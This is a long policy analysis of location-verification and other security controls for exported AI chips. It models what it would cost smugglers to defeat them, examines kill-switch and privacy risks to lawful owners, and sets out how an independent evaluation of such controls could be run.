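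The trial needs untouched seals as much as tampered ones, because stickers peel and wires fray, and inspectors can mistake this wear for tampering. If they wrongly judged 1 per cent of intact seals to be broken, a round of 119 checks at an honest site would have a 70 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation.

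## What would it cost to defeat a control on thousands of chips?

Johnston's teams found it much cheaper to repeat an attack on a seal than to carry it out for the first time. With a control on AI chips, the first defeat could cost millions of dollars more than the next one, which is why an estimate of the cost at scale, as the Chip Security Act requires, has to separate the two. A simple model does this:

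cost per chip = development cost ÷ number of chips + work and damage per chip + probability of getting caught × loss per chip

"Development" includes the research, equipment and test chips needed to find a working method. "Work and damage" covers the labour of using the method on each chip and the chips it ruins. The last term should include only the risk the control adds, because smugglers already run some risk without it.

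Suppose a network spends $5 million on a way to make diverted chips pass a location check, and uses it on 10,000 chips. Each chip takes $300 of work, and the control adds a 2 per cent chance of losing $30,000 per chip. These numbers are invented. The expected cost per chip is $1,400, made up of $500 for the method, $300 for the work and $600 for the expected loss. Each row below changes one input and keeps the others the same.

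| Input changed | New value | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1,400 |
| Number of chips | 100 | $50,900 |
| Number of chips | 100,000 | $950 |
| Development cost | $50 million | $5,900 |
| Work and damage per chip | $15,000 | $16,100 |
| Probability of getting caught | 50% | $15,800 |
| Loss per chip | $100,000 | $2,800 |

Even a tenfold increase in the cost of developing an attack would hinder a large operation less than a control that makes each chip laborious to alter or makes its absence likely to be noticed.

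### A program or a laboratory method

Suppose the network can choose between two attacks. A program would cost $5 million to develop and nothing to run on each chip. A laboratory method would cost $500,000 to develop, plus $8,000 per chip in labour and damage. The risk of getting caught would add $600 per chip to the cost of either attack.

| Chips | Program | Laboratory method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,600 | $13,600 |
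| 1,000 | $5,600 | $9,100 |
| 10,000 | $1,100 | $8,650 |
| 100,000 | $650 | $8,605 |

Below about 560 chips, the laboratory method is cheaper. Above that number, the program is cheaper, and its cost per chip keeps falling as the number of chips grows, while the laboratory method never costs less than $8,600 per chip. An evaluator with a small budget might find only the laboratory method and conclude that the control is expensive to defeat at any scale.

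The model counts every chip on which anyone uses the attack, which may be far more than one smuggler owns. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged cases ranging from a student with six chips to the Super Micro case, with about 80,000. The student could not pay for the research but might pay $1,000 for a finished program. A manufacturer can lower the count by fixing the flaw quickly. If an update stopped the program after it had been used on 2,000 chips, the cost in the original example would rise from $1,400 to $3,400, and the chips already in use might start failing the check again.

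### What smugglers earn

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s to China through 2025, about a third of China's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figures for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on the same CNAS work.

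An NVIDIA spokesperson put the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That figure covers only cases that reached a court. Epoch AI's count of public allegations alone comes to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China.

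One of the largest entries is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, of which NVIDIA could find the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI valued the missing ones at about $1.7 billion. More recently, El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that a Megaspeed executive allegedly facilitated at least $7.5 billion in shipments to Chinese companies. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control law, according to Infobae. If the allegation is true, a single network could spread the cost of developing an attack across well over 50,000 chips, so a $5 million project would cost less than $100 per chip.

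The price premium matters more for deterrence than the volume. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one of its cases, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million resold for $103 million, a premium of roughly $26,500 each. In another, 4,800 chips went from $180 million to $230 million, or about $10,400 each. Brokers, freight companies and shell companies take a share of that, so the smuggler's profit is smaller. But the $1,400 per chip in the example would use up only 5 to 13 per cent of the premium, and most smugglers would presumably pay it.

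Premiums also change with policy. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 ban on the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China, increased the incentive to smuggle. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that NVIDIA has stopped selling the more capable H200 there. If Chinese buyers can't replace those chips legally, the premium could rise, and a control that deterred smugglers last year might no longer deter them.

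### What smugglers stand to lose

The probability of getting caught is the hardest input to estimate. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of diverted computing power, but its range is 10 to 80 per cent, and it based these figures partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figures also include discoveries made long after the chips were gone. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on using mobile networks to authorise chips, notes that investigators reconstructed recent cases from shipping and payment records months or years later. In one case, the alleged exports began in October 2022 and the charges came in August 2025.

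A location check could shorten that delay, but the smuggler loses chips only if someone acts on its alerts. Suppose the check flags 90 per cent of diverted chips and officials follow up one alert in ten before the chips leave the country. The smuggler then has a 9 per cent chance of losing each chip, or an average loss of $2,700 if a chip costs $30,000. Improving the check to flag 99 per cent would raise the average loss to $2,970, while following up two alerts in ten instead would raise it to $5,400. The cost of defeating the control therefore depends partly on staffing. The Commerce Department has one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

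Timing also determines who bears the loss. Once a chip is running in Shanghai and the buyer has paid, US officials can't easily seize it, and a location control can't switch it off. The seller might still face arrest or lose access to new chips. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, has announced a stricter proposal for next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Such a control could raise the buyer's loss to the full price of the chip if the buyer couldn't remove the control.

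Attacks that require a lot of labour are also harder to keep secret than a program that one person runs overnight, because far more people could report them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) describes a proposed law, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to. If the fine were $10 million, a technician who had spent months altering chips could collect $1 million to $3 million for reporting it.

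### What the control costs to run

The defender's costs look small by comparison. Avellar and Grunewald cite IAPS's estimate of less than $1 million to develop the firmware for delay-based verification, and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the annual figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. A demonstration on H100s used servers rented from Google's cloud, so the real cost might be lower. Over five years, the total would be at most about $64 million. Spread over 100,000 chips, the cost would be $135 to $635 per chip, or about 2 per cent or less of a $30,000 chip's price.

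These figures omit the cost of false alarms, which could be much larger than the cost of the servers. If each alarm took $500 of staff time to resolve, ten false alarms a day would cost about $1.8 million a year. At CPV's best error rate, 100,000 chips would produce 2,000 false alarms a day, which would cost $365 million a year.

Government estimates don't fill this gap. The Congressional Budget Office expects the March version of the bill to require ten more employees at the Commerce Department, at an average of $240,000 each per year. It also expects companies to spend less than $214 million a year on the bill's private-sector mandate. That figure covers only providing information on request, not the chip security mechanisms themselves, because the office doesn't count requirements attached to an export licence as mandates. Semiconductor trade associations warned Congress in 2025 that the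 bill could come "at too great a cost", according to Transformer.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found ping-based verification more cost-effective than physical inspections. It recommends adding a small number of inspections to the ping-based system. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, dates the finding to September 2026 and describes the ping-based option as the cheapest. That is a different claim, because cost-effectiveness also depends on how many violators a check catches.

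That combination makes sense because a landmark server in Singapore can check fifty data centres for almost the same price as one, whereas every inspection requires another trip. If a visit cost $15,000, inspecting 200 sites four times a year would cost $12 million, about as much as the most expensive version of the landmark network. Inspecting only the 20 most suspicious sites equally often would cost $1.2 million.

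### Is a control that smugglers can evade still worth having?

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a mechanism can be valuable even if people can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. AI Frontiers similarly argues that early signals of suspicious activity would help officials investigate faster and raise the risk for smugglers.

Both arguments are right about the direction of the effect, but it could be negligible. If every smuggler added $1,400 to a chip that resells for $51,500, as in Epoch AI's 2,000-chip case, Chinese buyers would pay less than 3 per cent more. A company that badly needed the chips would hardly notice. A cost of $15,000 per chip would probably stop sellers with the smaller premium and greatly reduce the profits of the rest.

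The Foundation for American Innovation claims that ping-based checks would particularly deter large data centre projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument if each chip needs separate work or has its own chance of being detected. If each disguised chip independently had a one in 10,000 chance of triggering an alert, a site with 10,000 chips would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one alert, and a search could then expose the rest. But if one program fools the check in the same way for every chip, the disguises all succeed or fail together, and a larger project spreads the development cost over more chips. The foundation expects the checks to run inside confidential-computing environments, and Chuang and colleagues forged the attestations of some of these with less than $1,000 of equipment.

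Hoefer (2025) objects in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that honest companies would bear most of the burden while sophisticated networks would continue much as before. The numbers above partly support him. If a program reduced the smuggler's cost to a few hundred dollars, honest owners might pay about as much per chip as smugglers, and they would face all the false alarms.

Still, a cheap control doesn't have to stop much smuggling to justify its cost. Epoch AI estimates that about 280,000 chips reached China illegally in 2025. If a landmark network costing $12.5 million a year kept out 1 per cent of that number, it would cost about $4,500 per chip. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, 110,000 chips, it would cost about $11,400 per chip. Either might be a reasonable price for a government that considers these chips a threat to national security. The money would be wasted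 if the control prevented no smuggling, or if buyers got the same computing power some other way.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies that want computing power can rent it from data centres abroad. A rented chip in Malaysia stays there and passes every location check. Suppose a smuggled chip costs $45,000, plus $15,000 for power and housing over three years, while renting an equivalent chip for the same period at $2.50 an hour costs about $65,700. If a control adds $1,400 to the cost of the smuggled chip, smuggling is still cheaper. If it adds $10,000, renting becomes cheaper and the smuggler loses the sale, but the buyer gets nearly the same amount of computing for only $5,700 more than smuggling would have cost without the control.

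The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China already uses the cloud to bypass chip controls. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes computing power rented this way, much of which was legal when Epoch published the estimate in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers say they found statistical traces of Blackwell GPUs in several Chinese models, but that their method can't show where the GPUs were. The traces would be the same whether the chips were smuggled or rented.

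Renting became harder on 19 November 2026. Certain shipments now need a licence if the data centre will supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator can also need a licence before using chips it already has for such a customer. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House and would let the Commerce Department license remote access itself. Ansari points out that export controls assume officials can prevent this kind of access but don't give them a way to do so. Until officials can prevent it, a rule against renting may only encourage customers to hide who they are.

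Pushing buyers from smuggling to renting would still have some benefit, because a cloud company can cut off a customer and its records can show how much computing the customer used. A smuggled chip in Shanghai may keep working for years without any US oversight. The benefit is smaller than if buyers had no alternative, so an estimate of it should include how much Chinese companies' total computing power falls, not just how many chips stay in Malaysia.

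Smugglers may also find cheaper ways around the control. C4ADS (2026) traced restricted chips to China through university purchases as well as Southeast Asian shipping routes. Smugglers could also buy older chips that the control doesn't cover, or divert new ones before anyone installs them. A smuggling network that has to fool both a location check and an inspector must pay for both, but if it can avoid them by diverting chips from a warehouse for $200 each, defeating the control costs only $200 per chip.

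### Narrowing the estimate

| Input | Why it is uncertain | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | Another team might find a cheaper method | Several independent teams with fixed budgets, recording hours and equipment |
| Number of chips | Inventors may sell the method; an update may end it | Trying the finished attack on other models and firmware; timing the manufacturer's fix |
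| Work and damage | Inventors are faster and more careful than technicians | Technicians repeating the attack from written instructions |
| Probability of getting caught | It depends on officials as well as on the check | Mock diversions that the office receiving the alerts doesn't know about |
| Loss | Chips may be out of reach when the alert comes | Court records of seizures, fines and sentences |
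| Premium | It varies by model and with export policy | Regular surveys of resale prices |

A successful attack shows only that developing one costs no more than the team spent. A failed attempt shows even less, because a team that gave up after spending $2 million may have missed a method that costs $50,000.

The cost of repeating the attack is easier to measure, but estimating how often it ruins chips takes a large sample. Suppose technicians try it on 30 chips and ruin two. At $30,000 per chip, that adds an average of $2,000 to the cost of each attempt, far more than the $300 of labour in the original example. With only 30 chips, the 95 per cent interval for the share ruined runs from about 1 to 22 per cent, or roughly $250 to $6,600 per attempt. A test on three chips might have ruined none, which would have left the largest cost out of the estimate.

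The premium determines how precise the estimate has to be. If the tests put the cost of defeat between $900 and $8,000 per chip and the smugglers' profit is at least $10,000 per chip, cost alone won't deter them, and further testing won't change that. If the cost could be anywhere from $5,000 to $20,000, another round of tests could decide whether the control is worth requiring.

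## Can the control be turned against the chip's owner?

A control that smugglers can't cheaply evade might still be a bad idea if someone could use it against lawful owners. An outsider might break into it, an employee of the manufacturer might misuse it, or a government might pressure whoever runs it. Any of them might want to shut chips down, learn about the owner's work, or make an honest company look like a smuggler. How much harm they could do depends mostly on what the control can do.

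| Mechanism | What it has to be able to do | What someone who hijacked it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing check | Sign a random number | Learn a chip's rough location; make an honest chip look suspicious |
| Monitoring agent | Read data about the server and send it out | Learn how many chips the owner has and when they are busy; possibly take over the server |
| Expiring licence | Stop the chip when its licence runs out | Stop chips by blocking renewals |
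| Remote disabling command | Stop the chip on demand | Stop many chips at once |

### What the data reveals

A timing check sends out very little information. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that it would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, or even exactly where the chip is. The CAIS Action Fund says the check can locate a chip to within about 50 miles. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports, at third hand, a CSET figure of about 20 miles at best. A verifier with closer landmarks could narrow the area further than either figure.

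This hardly matters for a cloud company whose data centres are public knowledge, but it matters more for a defence laboratory. Each reply identifies a particular chip, so anyone who stole the verifier's records might be able to count the chips at a secret site. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group that opposed the Chip Security Act in 2025, raised this problem. American and allied governments use the same chips that companies export, so a flaw in the location mechanism could expose government chips too.

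That is a fair objection even to the mildest control. A verifier can reduce the risk by keeping only the result of each check and deleting the timings. The chip should also answer only approved landmark servers, because otherwise anyone could time its replies. Since the Act covers exports, a manufacturer could leave the feature off in chips it sells at home.

In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor who co-founded a chip-security company, describes a less intrusive alternative in which neighbouring systems ping one another to detect if one of them leaves. This shows the systems are still together without revealing where they are, but an owner could defeat it by moving the whole group.

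A monitoring agent reveals more. The CAIS Action Fund points out that the power data NVIDIA already collects could reveal a customer's training schedule, and argues that a rough location is a much smaller intrusion. That comparison is right about the amount of data but leaves out who receives it. A customer might gladly send NVIDIA error reports to get help with repairs but object to a US regulator seeing them. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA hasn't said whether the regulator will get Fleet Intelligence data outside audits. The data already has more than one use, since NVIDIA also collects anonymous fault data from all users to develop models that predict failures.

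### The backdoor dispute

Much of the public argument has been about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law feared that attackers could use the new mechanism to disable chips in hospitals or critical infrastructure, which could endanger lives if the surrounding systems had no safe way to shut down. It pointed to a clause in the original Senate bill about methods of modifying illicitly acquired chips, and concluded that manufacturers would in effect be installing a kill switch.

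The clause only required the government to examine whether such methods were feasible, and it had been removed by August 2025. The Center's other technical concern, that older chips could keep their vulnerabilities after the rules changed, is still relevant because it could apply to a timing check as well as a kill switch.

China's internet regulator made a more direct accusation on 31 July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the US government had let the company resume selling to China about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). It demanded an explanation and supporting documents under China's cybersecurity, data-security and personal-information laws, TRT World reports. NVIDIA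 replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. Within weeks, Beijing was urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot*).

The regulator's unnamed experts are weak evidence, and its mention of American proposals to add tracking doesn't show that the chips already had it. But a buyer can't easily settle the question alone, because failing to find a hidden disabling command doesn't prove that the chip lacks one. Gu and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for exposed keys.

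That August, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its best argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Good security puts several safeguards between an attacker and serious damage, but with a kill switch, one stolen key or one bad order might stop every chip that has it. Owners could never remove a switch built into the silicon. NVIDIA also cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that governments and industry worked together to fix, and argues that the law should require companies to repair vulnerabilities, not create them.

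NVIDIA's list of products at risk is less convincing. It includes game consoles and casino machines, which export controls on data-centre chips would mostly not affect. NVIDIA also does not count optional software that the user controls as a backdoor. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description when NVIDIA introduced it. It fits less well now that non-US neoclouds have to use it, although the agent still cannot disable a chip.

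Supporters of location checks rely on the same distinction. The CAIS Action Fund argues that a timing check could be transparent software that doesn't read workloads or affect performance, so a chip would keep computing normally even after someone moved it. Burga similarly says in Semiconductor Engineering that verification adds no real attack surface. He thinks geofencing does, because whoever can shut chips down might do so unilaterally. Requiring several parties to agree to a shutdown would help, but untrusted people might still find a way to trigger one.

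These replies answer the kill-switch and spyware charges against timing checks, but they overstate the case in two places. Any added software can have flaws, and NVIDIA's *Releases* page for the Fleet Intelligence agent lists a fix for a flaw that could have let outsiders insert commands into a database query. The fix was routine and isn't evidence of an attack. The CAIS Action Fund also claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the Act just doesn't require them.

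Critics also worry that a location check will lead to stronger controls. They have some reason to, because the IAPS report *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that regulators might one day use separate mechanisms to lock or slow chips remotely. Foster's licensing bill, planned for next year, would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. Congress would have to decide on that requirement separately, but an evaluator can examine how much easier today's control would make licensing.

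The main risk to owners comes from firmware updates. NVIDIA could already sign firmware that stopped a chip, but an owner can normally decline to install it. A rule that forced owners to accept every update would remove that protection, and the usual block on restoring old firmware would stop them from reversing an update. A location check with compulsory updates would therefore give the manufacturer, and any government able to pressure it, something close to a kill switch.

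### Framing an honest owner

An attacker without a chip's key can't make the chip appear to be in Shanghai, because nobody there could sign the reply. But the attacker could flood the owner's network so that replies arrive late or not at all. If officials treated missing replies as proof of smuggling, a competitor could use this attack to get an honest company into trouble.

A stolen key would produce much more convincing evidence. Someone near a landmark in Shanghai could use it to send prompt, correctly signed replies while the real chip stayed in Kuala Lumpur. Keys in discarded hardware are also a risk. Maarten Bron, of test-equipment company Keysight, warns in Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted a retired chip's identifiers could in theory make another chip impersonate it. The former owner would then need good disposal records.

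The verifier should send a fresh challenge from a landmark near the registered site before accusing anyone. Prompt answers from both cities within a few seconds would point to a copied key or a corrupted landmark, and the chip may never have moved. The owner also needs to see the signed replies and timings to dispute them. An evaluator could test this by giving a team one landmark, some control of the network and a copied test key, and asking it to get an honest owner accused. The evaluator would then measure how long the owner took to disprove the accusation.

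### How many lawful chips would fail?

Ordinary errors could harm honest owners even if nobody attacked the control. If a check wrongly fails 0.1 per cent of honest chips, each round of checks flags 100 chips in an honest fleet of 100,000. That rate is optimistic, since CPV's lowest measured rate was 20 times higher.

The total depends on how often the verifier checks. The last column assumes that failures are independent.

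| Frequency of checks | False flags per year | Chance that a given honest chip fails at least once in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1,200 | 1.2% |
| Weekly | 5,200 | 5% |
| Daily | 36,500 | 31% |
| Hourly | 876,000 | Over 99.9% |

In practice, failures would probably cluster. A badly routed connection might make the same few chips fail every day, which would affect fewer owners but harm each of them more. Flagging a chip only after three failures in a row would eliminate nearly all false flags if failures were independent. But if one failure in ten came from a lasting problem, such as a damaged cable, about 10 of the 100 chips would still be flagged. An evaluator has to measure how long failures last for honest owners, as well as how often they occur.

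Flags also need to be counted by owner, because a company with more chips is more likely to receive a false one. If each chip has a 0.1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged per round, a company with eight chips has a 0.8 per cent chance of at least one false flag per round, while a company with 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. A rule that suspended a customer after a single flag would mostly penalise companies for owning many chips.

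What happens after a failed check matters even more than how many checks fail. An email asking the owner to rerun the check costs almost nothing. If a failed check instead disabled the chip, and the 100,000 chips were running ten training jobs of 10,000 chips each, every job would lose an average of ten chips per round of checks. If each job then stopped for an hour, at $2.50 per chip-hour, the owners would lose $250,000 per round, or about $91 million a year with daily checks.

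For errors to interrupt each job only about once a year, the error rate would have to be below one in 3.65 million. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 11 million independent checks without an error, or nearly four months of daily checks across the whole fleet. A mechanism may therefore be accurate enough to prompt a phone call but not nearly accurate enough to disable a chip.

The wider export rules already place some burden on honest customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, complains that customers who have passed proper screening now face a whole new layer of compliance. He is still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helps them get approval. He can't yet know how a false alarm would affect them, because NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any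 penalties.

### Testing what the component can do

A code review is the natural place to start. The parts of NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence Agent* most worth reading first are those for attestation, enrolment and sending data out, which the public listing shows separately. The reviewer also has to examine the outside software the agent builds on. NVIDIA publishes a checksum, a short digital fingerprint, for each release. It shows that a download matches the file NVIDIA published, but not that NVIDIA made the file from the published code. To check that, the reviewer should build the program independently and compare the result with NVIDIA's file.

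NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only, but NVIDIA's instructions have the owner enrol it with administrator rights, and the agent then stores a login credential on the server. The evaluator should find out which rights the agent keeps after enrolment, because an attacker who replaced it or exploited a flaw in it could use those rights to do much more than read data. It is also worth testing what a thief could do with the credential. Ideally, it would allow reports about one machine and nothing else.

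An owner can check what the agent sends by having it write a sample of its output to a local file. An evaluator should compare that sample with the actual network traffic over several weeks, including after errors and updates, when the agent might send something unusual.

To test for misuse of authority, which code review can't reveal, the manufacturer could run an exercise with test signing keys and a few spare chips. Participants would play a dishonest employee, an intruder and an official with an improper order, and each would try to get a harmful update approved and installed. The exercise would show how many people had to agree to the update, whether the owner could refuse it, and how long it took to get the chips working again.

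### Does publishing the design help smugglers?

Security engineers normally assume that attackers know everything about a system except its keys. Publishing a component's design lets owners check what it does to them and lets outsiders find mistakes, as Blaze did with the Clipper chip.

Smugglers can read published code too, and it might save them months of research. But secrecy does little to protect a software agent, because an owner with administrator rights can reverse-engineer the program anyway. Secrecy is more useful when a control depends on surprise. For example, regulators should hide which servers an inspector will choose, and Tee and Happel's reserve fingerprinting functions would be much less useful if owners could study them in advance. It also makes sense to withhold details of a newly found flaw while the manufacturer fixes it, provided there is a deadline.

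More seriously, the published parts are the least dangerous ones. Anyone can read the Fleet Intelligence agent, but much of the firmware that handles the GPU's keys is closed, and outsiders can't inspect NVIDIA's signing systems. An attacker who wanted to stop thousands of chips would start with those closed parts. NVIDIA is unlikely to publish all of this, but it could let an independent laboratory read the code in confidence and publish a list of the commands the firmware accepts and who can send them. If buyers' governments helped choose the laboratory, its findings might reassure them more than NVIDIA's denial reassured the Chinese regulator.

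## What would a credible evaluation require?

A credible evaluation would have people try to get past the chip's firmware, the landmark servers, the sales records and the staff who respond to alerts, under rules fixed beforehand. Whether smugglers can get a chip to Shanghai unnoticed depends on all of these. An independent laboratory that only read NVIDIA's closed firmware could therefore not answer that question for an export official, though it could tell a buyer what the manufacturer is able to do to a chip.

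No government appears to have announced a test like this in 2025 or 2026. The closest third-party project is Lucid Computing's planned testbed of 16 H100s, where a government-funded institute will choose the attacks. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends a testing period before the Commerce Department mandates any particular approach. CSET compared location methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and warned that their shortcomings had received too little attention. Its comparison helps a regulator choose which method to test, but a company's implementation of that method could still be flawed.

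### Define the system and set the pass marks

The evaluator can start by tracing one alert from the chip to the resulting decision and listing every component and person involved. For a delay-based check, the list would include the root of trust, the firmware, the server around the chip, the landmark servers, the manufacturer's signing keys, the registry of where each chip should be, and the office that handles alerts. The published result should name anything the evaluator had to leave out, perhaps because a company refused access.

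CSET suggests that a third party certified by Commerce's export-control agency run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This is sensible, but the operator would be part of the system being tested, so another organisation would have to test it.

Next, Commerce describes the adversary and publishes the pass marks before anyone runs a test. Otherwise it might choose a pass mark to fit the results, such as allowing 5 per cent of diverted chips to pass the check after seeing that 3 per cent did. The rules should also specify how to count a chip that never replies and how many trials each claim needs.

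The right pass mark depends on what Commerce will do with the result. Under Huizenga's June text, the department can use its reports to recommend more flexible export rules for countries that receive chips with security mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues caution that governments might need extremely high confidence in a control before rolling back export restrictions. A check that catches 80 per cent of diverted chips is a clear gain if the chips were going to be exported anyway. But if Commerce allows the export of 50,000 extra chips because of the check, and smugglers try to divert a tenth of them, the check will miss about 1,000 chips that would otherwise not have been exported.

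### Give the testers an advantage

The testers should have the design documents, the source code, a chance to question the engineers, and enough spare chips to ruin some. They need this help even if smugglers don't get it, because the testers have only a few months, while smugglers can spend years on an attack and may bribe an employee for the documents.

The evaluator can still find out how much the help mattered by starting one team with only public information and giving it the documents after two months. If the team has already broken the control by then, secrecy provides little protection. If it succeeds only afterwards, the evaluator records that the attack needs inside knowledge, which raises its attack-potential score.

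Eight specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost $1 million for six months, and 60 chips at $30,000 each would cost another $1.8 million. The $2.8 million total is more than the Congressional Budget Office expects the whole Act to cost in an average year. A manufacturer could reduce the cost by lending chips that failed its performance tests but have a working root of trust. The testers would still need some fully working chips to confirm that a chip can compute normally after an attack.

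The contract matters as much as the budget. It should let the manufacturer correct factual mistakes but not veto findings, and should protect the testers from lawsuits. It should also set a deadline for publication, because otherwise a company could delay an embarrassing result by not finishing the repair.

### What each stage can find

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
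| Design review | Missing checks, excessive permissions, parts of the system that nobody protects | Faults in the manufactured chip; what staff do under pressure |
| Laboratory attacks | Which protections fail, with what access and at what cost | Error rates on real networks; attacks the team didn't think of |
| Network trials | How often honest chips fail and dishonest ones pass | Resistance to physical attack; whether anyone acts on an alert |
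| Staged diversion | How long the whole system takes to notice missing chips | Resistance to methods the exercise didn't use |

The design review should come first because it is cheap and helps identify what the laboratory should test. Reviewers take a claim such as "a chip in Shanghai cannot pass as one in Kuala Lumpur" and list everything that must be true for it to hold. For each item, they ask who could make it false and what would happen next. If they find that one clerk can change a chip's registered address, the manufacturer can fix that before anyone pays for laboratory time.

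In the laboratory, two teams should work separately to defeat the controls. Each should use all its allotted hours, even after an attack succeeds, because the first successful attack might cost $10,000 per chip and the next one $50. Technicians who had no part in the research would then repeat each successful attack to measure its cost at scale.

The manufacturer has to freeze its settings before the network trials, and the evaluator should choose sites the manufacturer has never seen. This avoids CPV's problem of tuning and testing on the same computers.

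Only the staged diversion tests the officials. A small control group, with Commerce's permission, would move registered servers to places they aren't supposed to be, supported by false paperwork. The office receiving alerts wouldn't know which cases were part of the exercise. The evaluator should schedule the exercise for a period with ordinary faults, such as power cuts and late shipments, because an office with nothing else to do would find the missing servers too easily.

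These exercises are expensive, so there will be few of them and the results will be imprecise. If the office caught 16 of 20 mock diversions, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Even so, an exercise might reveal problems that laboratory work would not, such as alerts sitting unread in a mailbox for three weeks.

### Score, repair and retest

The evaluator then scores the results against the five criteria described earlier, from false acceptance to recoverability, but shouldn't average the scores into a single grade. A control with excellent cryptography is still weak if anyone can edit its registry, because smugglers will use the easiest route.

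After the manufacturer repairs a flaw, the original team should confirm that its attack no longer works. A different team should then look for variations, because the repair may block only the exact attack already demonstrated. A flaw in the silicon may be impossible to repair on chips already sold, in which case the evaluation should list it as a remaining risk.

A certificate normally covers particular versions of the hardware and firmware, so even a small firmware update leaves the chip running code that the certificate does not cover. Owners may then have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware that nobody has certified. At one release a month, a chip in service for five years would run about 60 versions, and no evaluator could fully test each one.

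A practical compromise is for a reviewer to compare each release's code with the last tested version and rerun every attack that had ever worked. If the release changed the handling of keys, the start-up checks or the update process, the chip would go back to the laboratory for testing. Commerce could use attestation to calculate and publish the share of chips running a tested version.

Every result needs an expiry date, even if the firmware stays the same, because changes outside the chip can invalidate it. A network provider might build a faster cable route, a landmark might move, or the person who understood the registry might leave. Yearly retests would fit the annual assessments in the June text, but those assessments stop after three repeats, when some of the chips will still be in use.

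The final rule could also provide evidence between tests. Huizenga's text would let Commerce require companies to report signs of tampering, including attempts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" a mechanism. The next team could try attacks based on these reports.

### What a failed attack proves

A failed attack shows only that one team did not defeat the control with the budget and ideas it had. For example, evaluators who relied on the old estimate of what TEE.fail's equipment would cost could have missed the cheap attack.

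Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a control has a serious flaw, and a 40 per cent chance that a given team would find it. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to 37.5 per cent. If three such teams fail independently, it falls to about 18 per cent. But if the teams have similar training and tools, they may share blind spots, and the second and third failures would then lower the chance by much less.

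The evaluator usually has to guess that 40 per cent, but planted flaws can help to estimate it. The manufacturer could hide ten known flaws in a test version of the firmware. If the team found six, its detection rate would be around 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 26 to 88 per cent. The rate would apply only to the kinds of flaw the manufacturer had thought to plant, so it is more useful for showing that a team is weak than for showing that a control is strong.

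### Who could run it?

The ratings below are judgements based on how each arrangement works.

| Evaluator | Independence | Access | Skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Low | Complete | Knows the design best | Weeks |
| Cryptographic-module laboratory | Moderate | The module and its design documents | Strong on keys; weaker on networks and smuggling | Often a year or more |
| Common Criteria laboratory | Moderate | Varies with the level of evaluation | Strong on physical attacks at some laboratories | Months to over a year |
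| Open Compute Project reviewer | Moderate | Firmware, often with source code | Strong on firmware | Weeks to months |
| National laboratory | High from the manufacturer, low from the government | Could be complete, including classified information | Physical attacks, seals and field exercises | Months, plus contracting |
| Open bounty | High | Usually public information only | Very varied | Unpredictable |

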